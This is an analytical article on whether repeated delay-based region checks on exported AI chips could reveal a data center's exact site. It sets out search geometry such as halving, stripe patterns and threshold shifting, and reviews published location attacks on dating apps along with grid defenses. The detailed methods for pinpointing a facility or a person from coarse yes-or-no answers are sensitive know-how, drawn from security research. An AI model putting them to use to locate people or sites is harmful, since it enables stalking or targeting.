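# How repeated coarse location checks can reveal an AI data center's exact site

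## What a coarse location check asks and who learns the answer

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, and the United States restricts which countries can receive the most advanced ones. A region check is one way to enforce that restriction after a chip is sold. It gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip is inside a stated area, usually a country. The verifier requests the check and receives the result, while the operator runs the data center and is responsible for the chips in it.

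Each answer to a coarse location check rules out part of the map, so someone who collects enough answers about one building may be able to identify it, even though the verifier does not ask for a street address. How likely this is depends on how the check works and who keeps the extra data it produces.

### Why governments want to know the country

Location checks are a response to chip smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

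Sources disagree about how many chips are smuggled to China. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of industry objections by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled there in 2024. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 1, 2026, he accepted under oath that some chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman's account in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

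Officials can inspect sites in person. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is short of money and staff. Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, in a scheme that allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. A timed reply from the chip itself is harder to fake and doesn't require a visit.

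The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress by members of both parties in May 2025, would legally require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, which cites Bloomberg. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. This calls for location only at the country level. The department would choose among about four permitted methods, including timed signals and on-site audits. Press summaries that describe mandatory tracking, such as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*,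 go further than the committee's text.

Since then the sponsors have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's was still its Armed Services Committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Accounts from November differ on how far the Chip Security Act had advanced. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version already contained it. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that it was still being considered for inclusion. On December 3 Congress was still weighing the measures, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia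 scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), and the Chip Security Act had not become law.

If Commerce does get the choice, there are reasons to expect it to pick timed signals. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, calls them the hardest option to evade and adds that a research center, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found them the cheapest. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private, but never in writing.

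Nvidia is already requiring a form of location check by contract, without waiting for Congress to act. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server readings and communication delays to check whether a chip is at an authorized location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

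### One check from start to finish

Satellite positioning works badly inside data centers, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, estimates that faking it costs about $200. The report favors delay-based checks, which infer distance from the time a message takes. These are much less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to fake. The steps below follow a 2025 memo with the same title, which turns the idea into a procedure.

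For a setting, take an invented country, a perfect square 512 km on a side, with one data center somewhere inside it.

The verifier first needs landmark servers at known locations, which exchange timed messages with a chip to bound its distance from them. It can rent these servers from cloud providers. The landmarks then ping one another across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on the local network, and they repeat this calibration as the network changes. The operator opens its firewall to the landmarks, because ordinary security settings would block their messages.

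The chip then has to prove which chip it is. The manufacturer issues each chip a signed certificate and stores it in protected hardware, and the chip uses it to set up an encrypted connection with a first landmark. Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange, so an ordinary processor beside them handles the messages. That processor must pass on only what the AI chip has signed. If it could copy the chip's credentials, a smuggler could install the copy in a machine in the permitted country to reply while the real chip ran elsewhere.

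The first landmark then gives the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of where the chip is supposed to be. Each of them sends the chip a series of pings, typically 20, and records the round-trip time from sending each message to receiving the reply. It keeps the smallest value, since congestion and detours can only add delay.

A simple physical rule turns that time into a distance. Light in glass travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, which gives

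maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 1 ms means the chip is at most 100 km away. It may be much closer, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond.

Suppose a landmark at the center of the square country receives a chip's reply in 1 ms. The chip must then be within 100 km of the landmark. The nearest border is 256 km away, so the chip is inside the country and the answer to the region check is yes. If the reply took 3 ms, the limit would be 300 km. A circle of that radius extends 44 km beyond the border on every side, so the verifier would need another landmark, closer to the chip, to determine whether the chip is inside the country.

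The memo uses the calibrated limit instead of the physical one. Its landmarks use a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed distances, so the circles are smaller and occasionally wrong. Each landmark signs its distance estimate and shares it with the others. The feasible area is where the circles overlap, the set of places consistent with every answer so far. The chip passes if that area lies entirely inside the permitted country.

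The method is appealing largely because an operator can easily make a chip look farther away, but not nearer. Delaying the reply or sending it through a proxy server adds time, which only widens the circle. The operator can't prepare the reply in advance, because the chip has to respond to a fresh cryptographic challenge. There are exceptions, but they are expensive. A private fiber line without the usual detours can make a chip seem nearer than the calibration allows for. A radio link can get around even the limit based on signal speed in fiber, because its signal covers about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit for a 1 ms round trip to 150 km.

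A single bad reading proves little, since a busy network can make an honest owner look suspicious. Under the memo's design, the verifier therefore compares measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only when a suspicious pattern persists. One "check" in the legal sense may consist of many timings from many places. All of these timings go into somebody's records, however much or little they add to precision.

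### Who sees what

In the example, the verifier asked only whether the chip was in the country. Any round trip of up to 2.56 ms at the central landmark would have confirmed that it was. The landmark recorded 1 ms, which confines the chip to a smaller area around the landmark than the verifier needed to know. Some parties learn more of this extra information than others.

| Party | What it holds after one check | What remains possible in the example |
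|---|---|---|
| Landmark operator | The chip's identity and network address, raw round-trip times, distance estimates from other landmarks | A circle of about 31,400 km², 12% of the country, or less where other landmarks' circles exclude part of it |
| Verifier who receives an estimate | The feasible area computed from all landmarks | The same area |
| Verifier who receives only yes or no | The answer and its date | The whole country, 262,144 km² |
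| Anyone who obtains the logs | Identity, address, delays and answers for every date on record | Whatever all the records together leave open |

A landmark operator can know far more than the party that hired it to take the measurements, and the memo's design involves many such operators. The first landmark sends the chip's address and the distance estimates to the rest, so any participating landmark has enough information to redo the calculation. The memo suggests using rented cloud machines as landmarks and having network security companies help run them. A cloud provider that hosts a landmark could well compete with the operator whose chips the landmark times.

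The memo proposes running landmarks inside secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that outsiders cannot tamper with. The stated purpose is to prevent falsified measurements. Enclaves might also hide the measurements from the company that owns the machine, but they would have to be designed to do that, and the company would still handle the network traffic.

The network address deserves as much attention as the delays because it often points to a particular company, and sometimes to a city, without any timing. When a reading looks odd, the memo recommends tracing the path that messages take, comparing the address with databases of network layout, and asking internet providers and chip users how their networks run. These are sensible precautions against false accusations, but they also gather details that a coarse check was supposed to leave out. Some of those details could locate a building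 more precisely than a 100 km circle can.

Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*, separate the party that examines the location evidence from the party that acts on the result. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The result must state whether the machine is inside the approved area, but it need not include coordinates. The draft also offers a version that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so even the examining party never receives the coordinates. Both versions limit what one answer reveals, but several yes-or-no answers about different areas can still be combined to narrow down the machine's location.

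With Fleet Intelligence, a program on the operator's server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That service holds records for the customers of many operators. The tool is meant to let customers show officials during audits where their equipment is. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish location for that purpose, so outsiders cannot tell whether its records give a country, a city or something finer.

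### Whether the exact site needs protecting

This matters only if someone has a good reason to keep the site secret. Hoefer (2025) thinks such reasons exist. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, he argues that a tracking system would itself become a security weakness and could create a global footprint that does "more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". He does not explain how an attacker would use pings to locate a building, and he names no facility that anyone has found this way. Part of his argument is about satellite receivers and beacons, which a delay-based check does not need.

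The worry about revealing the site is reasonable because a large data center cannot move when its address gets out. A saboteur or a hostile army can use the address for as long as the building stands, and a rival can learn from it where a company is investing.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that timed signals give only an approximate location, within about 50 miles. It adds that the location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Transformer also reports that the method does not reveal exact locations.

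This is a fair description of one measurement. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 20,300 km², or 8% of the square country, and nobody could find a building from that alone. But the reply depends on the whole record being no more precise than a single measurement, which is true only if later measurements add no information. Keeping the data with companies addresses concerns about government surveillance, but it does little for an operator worried about a break-in at the company.

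Krishnan and colleagues argue that the location of a server in a known data center is "typically not sensitive" because it may already be in public records or contracts. For such sites, they consider raw coordinates appropriate and a zero-knowledge proof needless overhead. Their document is an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard. Their argument is still strong, since many commercial data centers are easy to spot, but it applies only to known data centers. They also advise implementers not to collect or keep precise location data unnecessarily, and they leave room for different rules for different classes of machine.

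The US government often already has a good idea of where a site is. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export license applications and filings list quantities and end users, and that data centers with a special pre-approved status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Export law was never likely to let an operator hide a site from the Commerce Department. Hiding it from the landmark hosts, other governments and anyone who steals a log is a more modest goal, and a region check could in principle meet it.

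How much leaked delays reveal probably differs from site to site. They may reveal little about a well-known commercial campus beyond which chips are in it, but they could expose the location of a facility that its owner has tried to keep out of public view.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much repeated checks would reveal about the location of AI chips. The accuracy studies that the memo cites treat a precise result as a success rather than a loss of privacy. The memo discusses ways to cheat or disable the check at some length, but it doesn't discuss an operator who complies with every request and still wants to keep the address private. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification "Not Invasive", but that rating concerns the access a method requires, and a method that requires no access to a building can still help someone find it. For now, any estimate of the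 leak has to rely on geometry and on how the same geometry has already been used to locate people carrying phones.

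## How yes-or-no answers narrow the map

Anyone who collects region-check answers about one building can keep a map of where it might still stand. The map begins with the whole country. When a check on some region returns yes, the collector crosses out everything outside that region, and when it returns no, everything inside. What remains is the feasible area:

feasible area = starting area ∩ every region that returned yes ∩ the outside of every region that returned no

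The symbol ∩ means the part the areas have in common. The arithmetic below assumes that every answer is correct and that the data center does not move. Real delay measurements contain errors, so an actual search would be messier.

Under those assumptions, the feasible area can shrink or stay the same but never grow. Repeating an old question adds no information. The order of the answers doesn't matter, nor does who asks the questions, so two verifiers who each ask one harmless question can pool their answers and get the same map as a single verifier who asks both.

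Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea in *Anosy* to software that releases yes-or-no facts about a secret, such as a phone user's position. They call the remaining possibilities "attacker knowledge" and make the worst-case assumption that an attacker sees every answer the program releases. This assumption also makes sense for region checks, since several companies may hold the logs.

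### Why a no also narrows the map

Three landmark servers are near the middle of the invented country, each 100 km from the other two. For each landmark in turn, the verifier asks whether the chip is within 100 km.

A yes at the first landmark leaves a circle of 31,416 km². A yes at the second leaves only the overlap of two circles, a lens of 12,284 km². The third circle covers a little over half of that lens, so a no at the third landmark narrows the search more than a yes, leaving 5,236 km² instead of 7,048 km².

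A no to the first check would have narrowed the search much less, ruling out one circle and leaving 230,728 km², or 88% of the country. How much an answer narrows the search depends on how much of the feasible area the region covers. A no rules out little if the region is small, but it nearly locates the site if the region covers almost all of the remaining area. A yes for the whole country rules out nothing if everyone already knows the site is there.

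In a timed check, a no doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion can make a nearby chip look distant. Treating every no as correct therefore assumes the searcher has more information than a single timing would provide.

### How measured distances differ

Ordinary trilateration uses distances instead of yes-or-no answers. *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2024), a study of dating apps, defines it as finding the point where three circles meet, each drawn around a known position with the measured distance as its radius. If a site is exactly 80 km from a landmark, it lies on the rim of the circle, not inside it. A second distance usually leaves two points where the rims cross. A third exact distance narrows these to one point, whereas the three yes-or-no answers above left thousands of square kilometers.

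In *Evaluating the Privacy Guarantees of Location Proximity Services*, Argyros, Petsios and colleagues examined apps that show which users are nearby, and distinguished exact distances from disks and rings. A disk gives only an upper limit on distance, and a timed reply from a chip gives only a disk. A ring also gives a lower limit. A ring between 90 and 100 km from a landmark covers 5,969 km², less than a fifth of the full 100 km disk.

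### The fewest answers that guarantee a result

When the verifier asks whether the site is in a given region, that region splits the area still feasible into a part inside it and a part outside it. At least one of these parts is half of the area or more, and the site may be in that part. So no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining area.

After n answers, an unlucky search that began with area A still has at least A/2ⁿ to look through. To guarantee that no more than area a remains, the searcher needs

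A/2ⁿ ≤ a, which means n ≥ log₂(A/a),

rounded up to a whole number. The logarithm counts how many times A has to be halved to reach a. An answer that halves the possibilities carries one bit of information, and Variani, Lahouel and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization*, put the limit in those terms: n yes-or-no questions can yield at most n bits. This holds for regions of any shape, and it holds whether or not the questioner sees each answer before choosing the next question.

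The invented country covers 512 × 512 = 262,144 km², which is 2¹⁸. Narrowing it to 1 km² therefore takes at least 18 yes-or-no answers, and halving the remaining area with each answer takes exactly 18.

Say the data center stands in the square kilometer that begins 300 km east and 205 km north of the country's southwest corner. The verifier first asks whether the chip is more than 256 km east of the western border. The answer is yes, so the western half drops out. The next dividing line goes through the middle of what remains, at 384 km, and the answer is no. The later lines are at 320 km (no), 288 km (yes), 304 km (no), 296 km (yes), 300 km (yes), 302 km (no) and 301 km (no). Nine answers have now confined the site to a strip 1 km wide, between 300 and 301 km. Nine more do the same from south to north. If the verifier alternates between the two directions, the feasible area shrinks like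 this:

| Answers so far | Feasible area | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262,144 km² | 512 × 512 km |
| 2 | 65,536 km² | 256 × 256 km |
| 4 | 16,384 km² | 128 × 128 km |
| 6 | 4,096 km² | 64 × 64 km |
| 8 | 1,024 km² | 32 × 32 km |
| 10 | 256 km² | 16 × 16 km |
| 12 | 64 km² | 8 × 8 km |
| 14 | 16 km² | 4 × 4 km |
| 16 | 4 km² | 2 × 2 km |
| 18 | 1 km² | 1 × 1 km |

Eight answers rule out more than 99% of the country but still leave an area the size of a large city. Twenty-five answers would leave about 7,800 m², roughly a soccer field, which is smaller than many data centers. The size of the country hardly matters, because doubling it adds only one question.

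The bound applies only to searches that are guaranteed to succeed, so a lucky searcher can finish with fewer questions. Guria and colleagues give an example on a map of whole-number coordinates. The searcher asks whether a user is within 100 units of a given point, adding the east-west and north-south distances, so each region is a diamond containing 20,201 points. In the example, two of these diamonds share only one point. If both answers are yes, the user is at that point. But a no to the second question would have left the other 20,200 points of the first diamond, so the searcher could not have counted on finishing in two questions.

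The questions don't have to split the area exactly in half either. If each answer ruled out at least a quarter of the remaining area, 44 answers would be enough to narrow the whole country to 1 km². If each ruled out at least a tenth, 119 would be enough.

Argyros and colleagues analyze a search in which each question can ask only whether the target is within a fixed distance of a chosen point. Their method has two stages. It first covers the map with disks of that radius and asks about each until one returns yes. Then it draws a rectangle around the places still possible and slides a disk in from one end, stopping just before the disk would cover more than half of those places. It asks whether the target is inside the disk, keeps the places inside after a yes or those outside after a no, and repeats. The second stage needs a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the disk's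 radius, and they prove that no deterministic method can do fundamentally better than the two stages combined.

Getting the first yes can take more questions than narrowing down the location afterward. Covering the invented country takes at least nine disks with a 100 km radius, and searching the disk that contains the site then takes at least 15 more answers. With a 5 km radius, covering the country takes more than 3,300 disks, although only about seven answers remain after the first yes. Large regions therefore work better for searching a large map, and questions that each cover hundreds of kilometers leave an operator's site less safe than finer questions would, at least early in the search.

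Someone who can choose each question after seeing the last answer needs very few extra questions when limited to simple ones, such as which side of a straight boundary the target is on. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) considers a target in an ordered list where some entries are likelier than others. Asking only "does it come before this entry?" and "is it this entry?" finds the target with, on average, at most one question more than the theoretical minimum.

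### Preset questions with simple boundaries

A verifier may instead choose all its questions before it sees any answers. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019) lists practical reasons to do so: the verifier can ask the questions at the same time, needs less computation and doesn't have to feed answers back into the design. Choosing the questions in advance can also limit what the verifier learns, though how much depends on which regions it asks about.

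When the boundaries are straight, preset questions narrow the location much less than adaptive ones. Nine preset north-south lines cut the 512 km width into ten strips of 51.2 km, while nine adaptive answers reached a strip 1 km wide. Variani and colleagues show that, in one dimension, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n+1) with n preset intervals and 1/2ⁿ with n halvings. If the verifier places nine evenly spaced lines in each direction, its 18 answers leave a square of 2,621 km².

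Most preset lines add no information. Once an answer puts the site in the eastern half, the verifier can predict the answer for every north-south line in the western half, so an adaptive questioner would skip those lines.

Tilting the lines helps only a little, because any two straight lines cross at most once, so 18 of them can produce at most 172 combinations of answers. Two circles can cross twice, which raises the maximum to 308 for 18 preset circles. By contrast, an adaptive search with 18 questions can end in any of 262,144 places.

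Telling every square kilometer from every other with preset straight boundaries takes a line between each pair of neighboring columns and each pair of neighboring rows. That is 511 lines in each direction, or 1,022 in total. Gledel and Parreau (2017) prove in *Identification of points using disks* that no arrangement of straight boundaries can use fewer. They treat each square as a point on a grid, with 2,044 points around the outer edge. A boundary has to pass between each edge point and the next. A straight line can cross the grid's edge at most twice, so the 2,044 gaps require at least 1,022 lines.

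Less regular layouts can require many more lines. *On Separating Points by Lines* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2017) shows that n points scattered at random need roughly n²ᐟ³ lines, compared with about 2√n for a square grid. For 262,144 points, that is on the order of 4,100 lines instead of about 1,000. Random scattering puts many pairs of points very close together, and a single line can separate only a few of them. If the points are all corners of one convex polygon, the number rises to n/2, or 131,072.

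### How stripes do it in 18

The preset list becomes short again if a region may consist of separate pieces. Divide the country from west to east into stripes of equal width, and let the region contain every second stripe, starting with the second one. The verifier prepares nine of these patterns, with stripes 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 km wide. It prepares nine more that run from south to north. For the site used above, the answers are:

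| Stripe width | West to east | South to north |
|---|---|---|
| 256 km | yes | no |
| 128 km | no | yes |
| 64 km | no | yes |
| 32 km | yes | no |
| 16 km | no | no |
| 8 km | yes | yes |
| 4 km | yes | yes |
| 2 km | no | no |
| 1 km | no | yes |

Adding the widths that returned yes gives the position, which is 256 + 32 + 8 + 4 = 300 km from west to east and 128 + 64 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 205 km from south to north. Each answer gives one binary digit of a coordinate, with yes as 1 and no as 0. None of the questions depends on an earlier answer, so the verifier can ask all 18 at once. Variani and colleagues call such questions dyadic and show that they do as well as the best possible adaptive search when no answers are wrong.

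The stripe patterns still use all 1,022 lines. The narrowest pattern in each direction contains all 511 of that direction's boundaries, and the wider patterns reuse some of them. But a single question can now cover hundreds of boundaries. Limiting a verifier to 20 questions would be strict if each question used one straight boundary chosen in advance, but it would allow all 18 stripe patterns. The permitted shape of a region therefore matters as much as the number of questions.

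A check that divides a country into 1 km stripes would clearly not look like an ordinary region check. A long list of approved districts or plots of land could narrow down the location in a similar way without looking odd, since it can also include hundreds of pieces scattered across a map. Requiring each region to be in one piece would not solve the problem, because a thin corridor along the border can join the stripes into a comb. Checking against the comb gives the same answers as checking against the stripes, except in the corridor.

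A stricter rule would allow only convex regions, which have no gaps or dents. That excludes stripes and combs, and it can make a search very long if all the questions are fixed in advance. According to *Separation with restricted families of sets* (2015), some arrangements of n points need at least n/(2 log n + 2) preset convex regions to tell them all apart, or about 6,900 regions for 262,144 points. This bound applies to awkward arrangements, not necessarily to every map. A questioner who chooses each region after hearing the previous answer can get from the country to 1 km² with 18 convex regions, by dividing a rectangle into two smaller rectangles each time.

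Stripes also show that area can be a misleading measure of how close a searcher is. A yes to the 1 km pattern alone halves the feasible area, but the remaining 131,072 km² is spread over the entire country. *Resolution Limits of 20 Questions Search Strategies for Moving Targets* (2021) makes the general point that two questions can remove the same amount of uncertainty even though one determines a major digit of the position and the other a minor one. If the widest west-to-east answer were missing from the table, the searcher would be left with two squares 256 km apart, whereas if the narrowest were missing, the squares would be side by side. The difference may matter little to an attacker who can look at satellite images, since there are only two places to inspect in either case.

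### Three ways to change a question

A new answer narrows the map only if its question differs from earlier ones and divides the area where the data center could still be. There are three practical ways to do this with delay-based checks.

The first way to narrow the map is to use a new landmark. The distance limit can stay at 100 km, because a circle around a different server divides the map along a different line. *Potential mass surveillance and privacy violations in proximity-based social applications* (Puglisi, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, 2016) describes a version of this from research on sensor networks, in which several verifiers each confirm that a device is within a certain circle and together determine its location. This can happen even if nobody is trying to find the building, because a verifier that rents its landmarks from cloud companies may replace a few every year, and each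 replacement adds a circle to the record.

Another way to narrow the location is to shift or resize the region. *All Your Location are Belong to Us* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) uses shifting against apps that refuse to show distances below a set minimum. In the invented country, suppose a check has confirmed that the chip is inside a square region 200 km on a side. The verifier moves the region 100 km east and asks again. The moved region covers only the eastern half of the old one, so either answer halves the feasible area. The verifier then shifts the region north or south to halve the remainder in the other direction. Each later shift puts an edge of the region through the middle of what is left. After 16 answers, the site must lie in a square 0.78 km on a side, although every question concerned a region of 40,000 km². A minimum region size therefore does not, on its own, limit the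 final precision. Resizing works the same way, since only the position of the edge matters.

The verifier can also keep the same landmark and change the distance threshold. In the example, the verifier already knows that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark at the center of the country. The data center is actually about 67.3 km from that landmark. The verifier asks whether the chip is within 50 km, and the answer is no. Further checks show that it is within 75 km, outside 62.5 km, within 68.75 km, outside 65.63 km, outside 67.19 km and within 67.97 km. From these seven yes-or-no answers, the verifier knows that the distance is between 67.19 and 67.97 km, a range of less than a kilometer.

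The feasible area is then a thin ring of about 332 km², down from 31,416 km². If the verifier does the same at two more landmarks within 100 km of the site, it will have used 21 answers to get the three distances that trilateration requires. Halving the area directly would be slightly quicker, but this method needs only three servers and no unusual regions.

Someone may move a threshold for innocent reasons. For example, each routine recalibration of the landmarks can convert the same round-trip time into a different distance. The last step in the example, from 67.19 to 67.97 km, corresponds to less than 8 millionths of a second of round-trip time, which is too small to measure reliably on a real network. The first few steps are coarser and easier to achieve.

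Dhondt and colleagues use the term "oracle trilateration" for the equivalent attack on a phone user. The attacker reports false positions to the app, moving a little each time until "nearby" changes to "not nearby". The distance from that last position to the victim equals the app's threshold. Doing this in three directions gives three distances. A landmark server is harder to move than a phone's reported position, but a verifier that can adjust the threshold doesn't need to move it.

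## What location attacks on phone users achieved

The closest experimental evidence on coarse location answers comes from dating apps and social networks. These services store a user's exact position but show other people only a rough distance, a "nearby" or "not nearby" label, or a place in a sorted list. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly turned such answers into positions accurate to tens of meters or better by reporting false positions for themselves and querying the app again.

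### How few questions it took

*Where's Wally?* (Polakis, Argyros and colleagues, 2015) treats finding a user as a search over a grid of points. The team examined ten services and attacked four that disclosed distance in very different ways.

The number of questions an attacker needs depends on what the app discloses. If the app reveals only whether a user is within a fixed distance, the attacker needs the logarithmic search that Argyros and colleagues, largely the same team, also analyze.

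Apps that round distances usually round more finely at close range, and the attacker can exploit this. She takes three rounded distances, works out roughly where the target must be, moves there and measures again with smaller rounding errors. Once she reaches the finest rounding step, δ, she asks only whether the target is within δ and roughly halves the remaining places with each answer. The total is

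3 × (number of rounding levels) + a term that grows with log δ,

and the team proves that no deterministic method can beat this by more than a constant factor.

Random noise makes the search much slower. If noise with a spread of σ makes the app's answers unreliable near the threshold, any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to σ²/ε² to place the target within a small distance ε. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many questions, whereas without noise it takes only about two more questions.

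The team tested these methods on accounts that it had created and placed at known positions, mostly in New York.

| Service | What it disclosed | Average number of questions | Accuracy for a stationary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Distance rounded to half a mile or a mile | About 20 | Always within 5 m |
| Swarm, Foursquare's app for meeting friends | One of six distance bands on screen, and a distance in 30 m steps in the data sent to the phone | 56, or 18 for a quicker version | 95% within 16 m, or within 30 m for the quicker version |
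| Grindr | Only the order of nearby users, where users hid their distance | 58 | 67% within 10 m, 98% within 19 m |
| Skout | Rounded distance with random noise | 1,400 | 37 m on average |

Facebook never showed a distance more precisely than to the half mile (about 800 m), yet the attack located every stationary target to within 5 m in about three seconds. The coarse rounding gave so little protection because the rounded value changed at an exact distance, just as "nearby" changes to "not nearby" at an exact distance. The tests slightly overstate the attack's accuracy, since a real phone's positioning error would add some meters.

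In the Grindr attack, the team assumed it already knew the target was inside a circle with a 600 m radius. It didn't need such a small starting area on Swarm, where the largest distance band had a radius of about 64 km. With a band that large, 28 queries were enough to cover New York State and 850 were enough to cover the continental United States.

Skout's noise was the hardest defense to beat. Skout gave neighboring points the same error, so querying again from almost the same spot didn't help. The team first measured how the noise behaved, using two accounts of its own, then queried from hundreds of positions and calculated the location that best fit the answers. This took about 70 times as many queries as the Facebook attack, but Skout accepted queries from strangers, so the team could divide the work among several accounts.

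Polakis and colleagues recommend using a grid to defend against these attacks. Before calculating any distance, the service replaces the user's location with the center of the square grid cell that contains it. Repeated queries then can't locate a stationary user more precisely than the cell. If the user is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell with sides of length δ, the average distance from the center is about 0.38δ. A half-mile cell would have raised the attack's error on Facebook from under 5 m to about 300 m. However, the distances shown to friends could be wrong by up to √2 × δ, or 0.7 miles.

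A grid protects the target only if the app moves the target to a grid point before calculating distances. Swarm already had a grid of roughly 250 m cells when the team attacked it, but it calculated distances from the user's real position. A dating app called MeetMe moved the person asking to a grid point and left the target in place, which protected the target no better. Even with a correct grid, a moving person reveals extra information when crossing from one cell to the next, and someone who knows the target's habits may know of only one likely place in the cell.

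After the team disclosed the attacks, Facebook and Foursquare adopted grids of this kind, and Facebook tested its grid with the team's testing software. Grindr and Skout had not told the team of any changes by the time the paper came out.

### Which fixes were still working in 2023

In January 2023, Dhondt and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium tested 15 dating apps with at least 10 million downloads each. The researchers could report false positions to the apps and, in some of them, choose how far away the app searched for people. They sorted the apps by which kind of trilateration worked, rather than counting questions.

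Attackers could find a user's location on six apps. On Grindr, they could use trilateration with exact distances. Happn rounded its distances, but attackers could search for the points where the rounded value changed. The yes-or-no method worked on Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily, which let users filter for people within a chosen range and used exact distances to apply the filter. Attackers only needed to see whether a profile appeared under a given filter, so the method worked even on Hinge and Hily, which displayed no distances.

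Of the attacks in these studies, the filter attack most resembles a region check, because each answer was a single yes or no and the attacker could adjust the threshold. TechRadar's *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location* gives the attack's accuracy as two meters for all six apps. That can't be right for Grindr, because its app rounded coordinates before sending them to the company, so an attacker could only narrow a user's location to a square up to 111 meters on a side.

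Seven apps resisted attack. Tinder used a grid with one-mile cells, and LOVOO used one with one-kilometer cells. POF, Meetic, MeetMe, Tagged and OkCupid placed each user in a town and calculated distances between towns. The researchers could not test the remaining two, Tantan and Jaumo, because they couldn't reproduce the digital signatures on those apps' requests.

Five of the apps had a history of successful attacks, which makes it possible to see how earlier repairs had fared.

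| App | Earlier attack that worked | Result in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Exact distances, 2014 | Resisted, with a grid |
| POF | Exact distances, 2014 | Resisted, with towns |
| LOVOO | Exact distances, 2019 | Resisted, with a grid |
| Grindr | Exact distances, 2014 and 2018 | Exact distances still worked |
| Bumble | Rounded distances, 2021 | Yes-or-no answers worked, through the filter |

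The apps that resisted the attacks had all stopped using exact positions in their calculations. When a company changed only what its app displayed, researchers usually found the same information elsewhere. The sample is small, but it is better evidence for grids than the 2015 paper, because popular apps had used these defenses for years.

Dhondt and colleagues reported their findings to all 15 vendors. Twelve acknowledged them, and nine of those said they had deployed fixes. The fixes covered leaks of many kinds of personal data, including location. The published tests were done before the fixes, so the only evidence that the location fixes worked is the vendors' own statements.

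### Hiding the distance but keeping the order

In August 2014, after a security firm publicized the exact-distance attack, Grindr let users hide their distance. But it kept sorting nearby users from closest to farthest, including those who had hidden their distance.

Hoang, Asano and Yoshikawa (2016), in *Your Neighbors Are My Spies*, showed how to locate a phone user from a list of nearby users sorted by distance. A user who appears between two others in the list is farther away than the first and closer than the second. If those two are 900 m and 1 km away, the target is somewhere in a ring of about 0.60 km². An attacker who controls both neighboring accounts can move them closer together while keeping the target between them. With the accounts at 990 m and 1 km, the ring shrinks to about 0.06 km². Repeating this from other positions produces more rings, and the target is where they overlap.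 Limiting how often anyone may request the target's distance would not stop this attack, because the attacker never requests it.

Hornet, another dating app, had stronger protection. It added random amounts to distances below 1 km, let users hide even these altered distances, and left some people off the main screen at random. The researchers worked out the pattern of the noise by comparing true and displayed distances at about 3,000 locations. But they didn't need the displayed distances, because the app sorted people by distance and they knew where their own accounts were. A separate list of favorites was sorted the same way and included people missing from the main screen.

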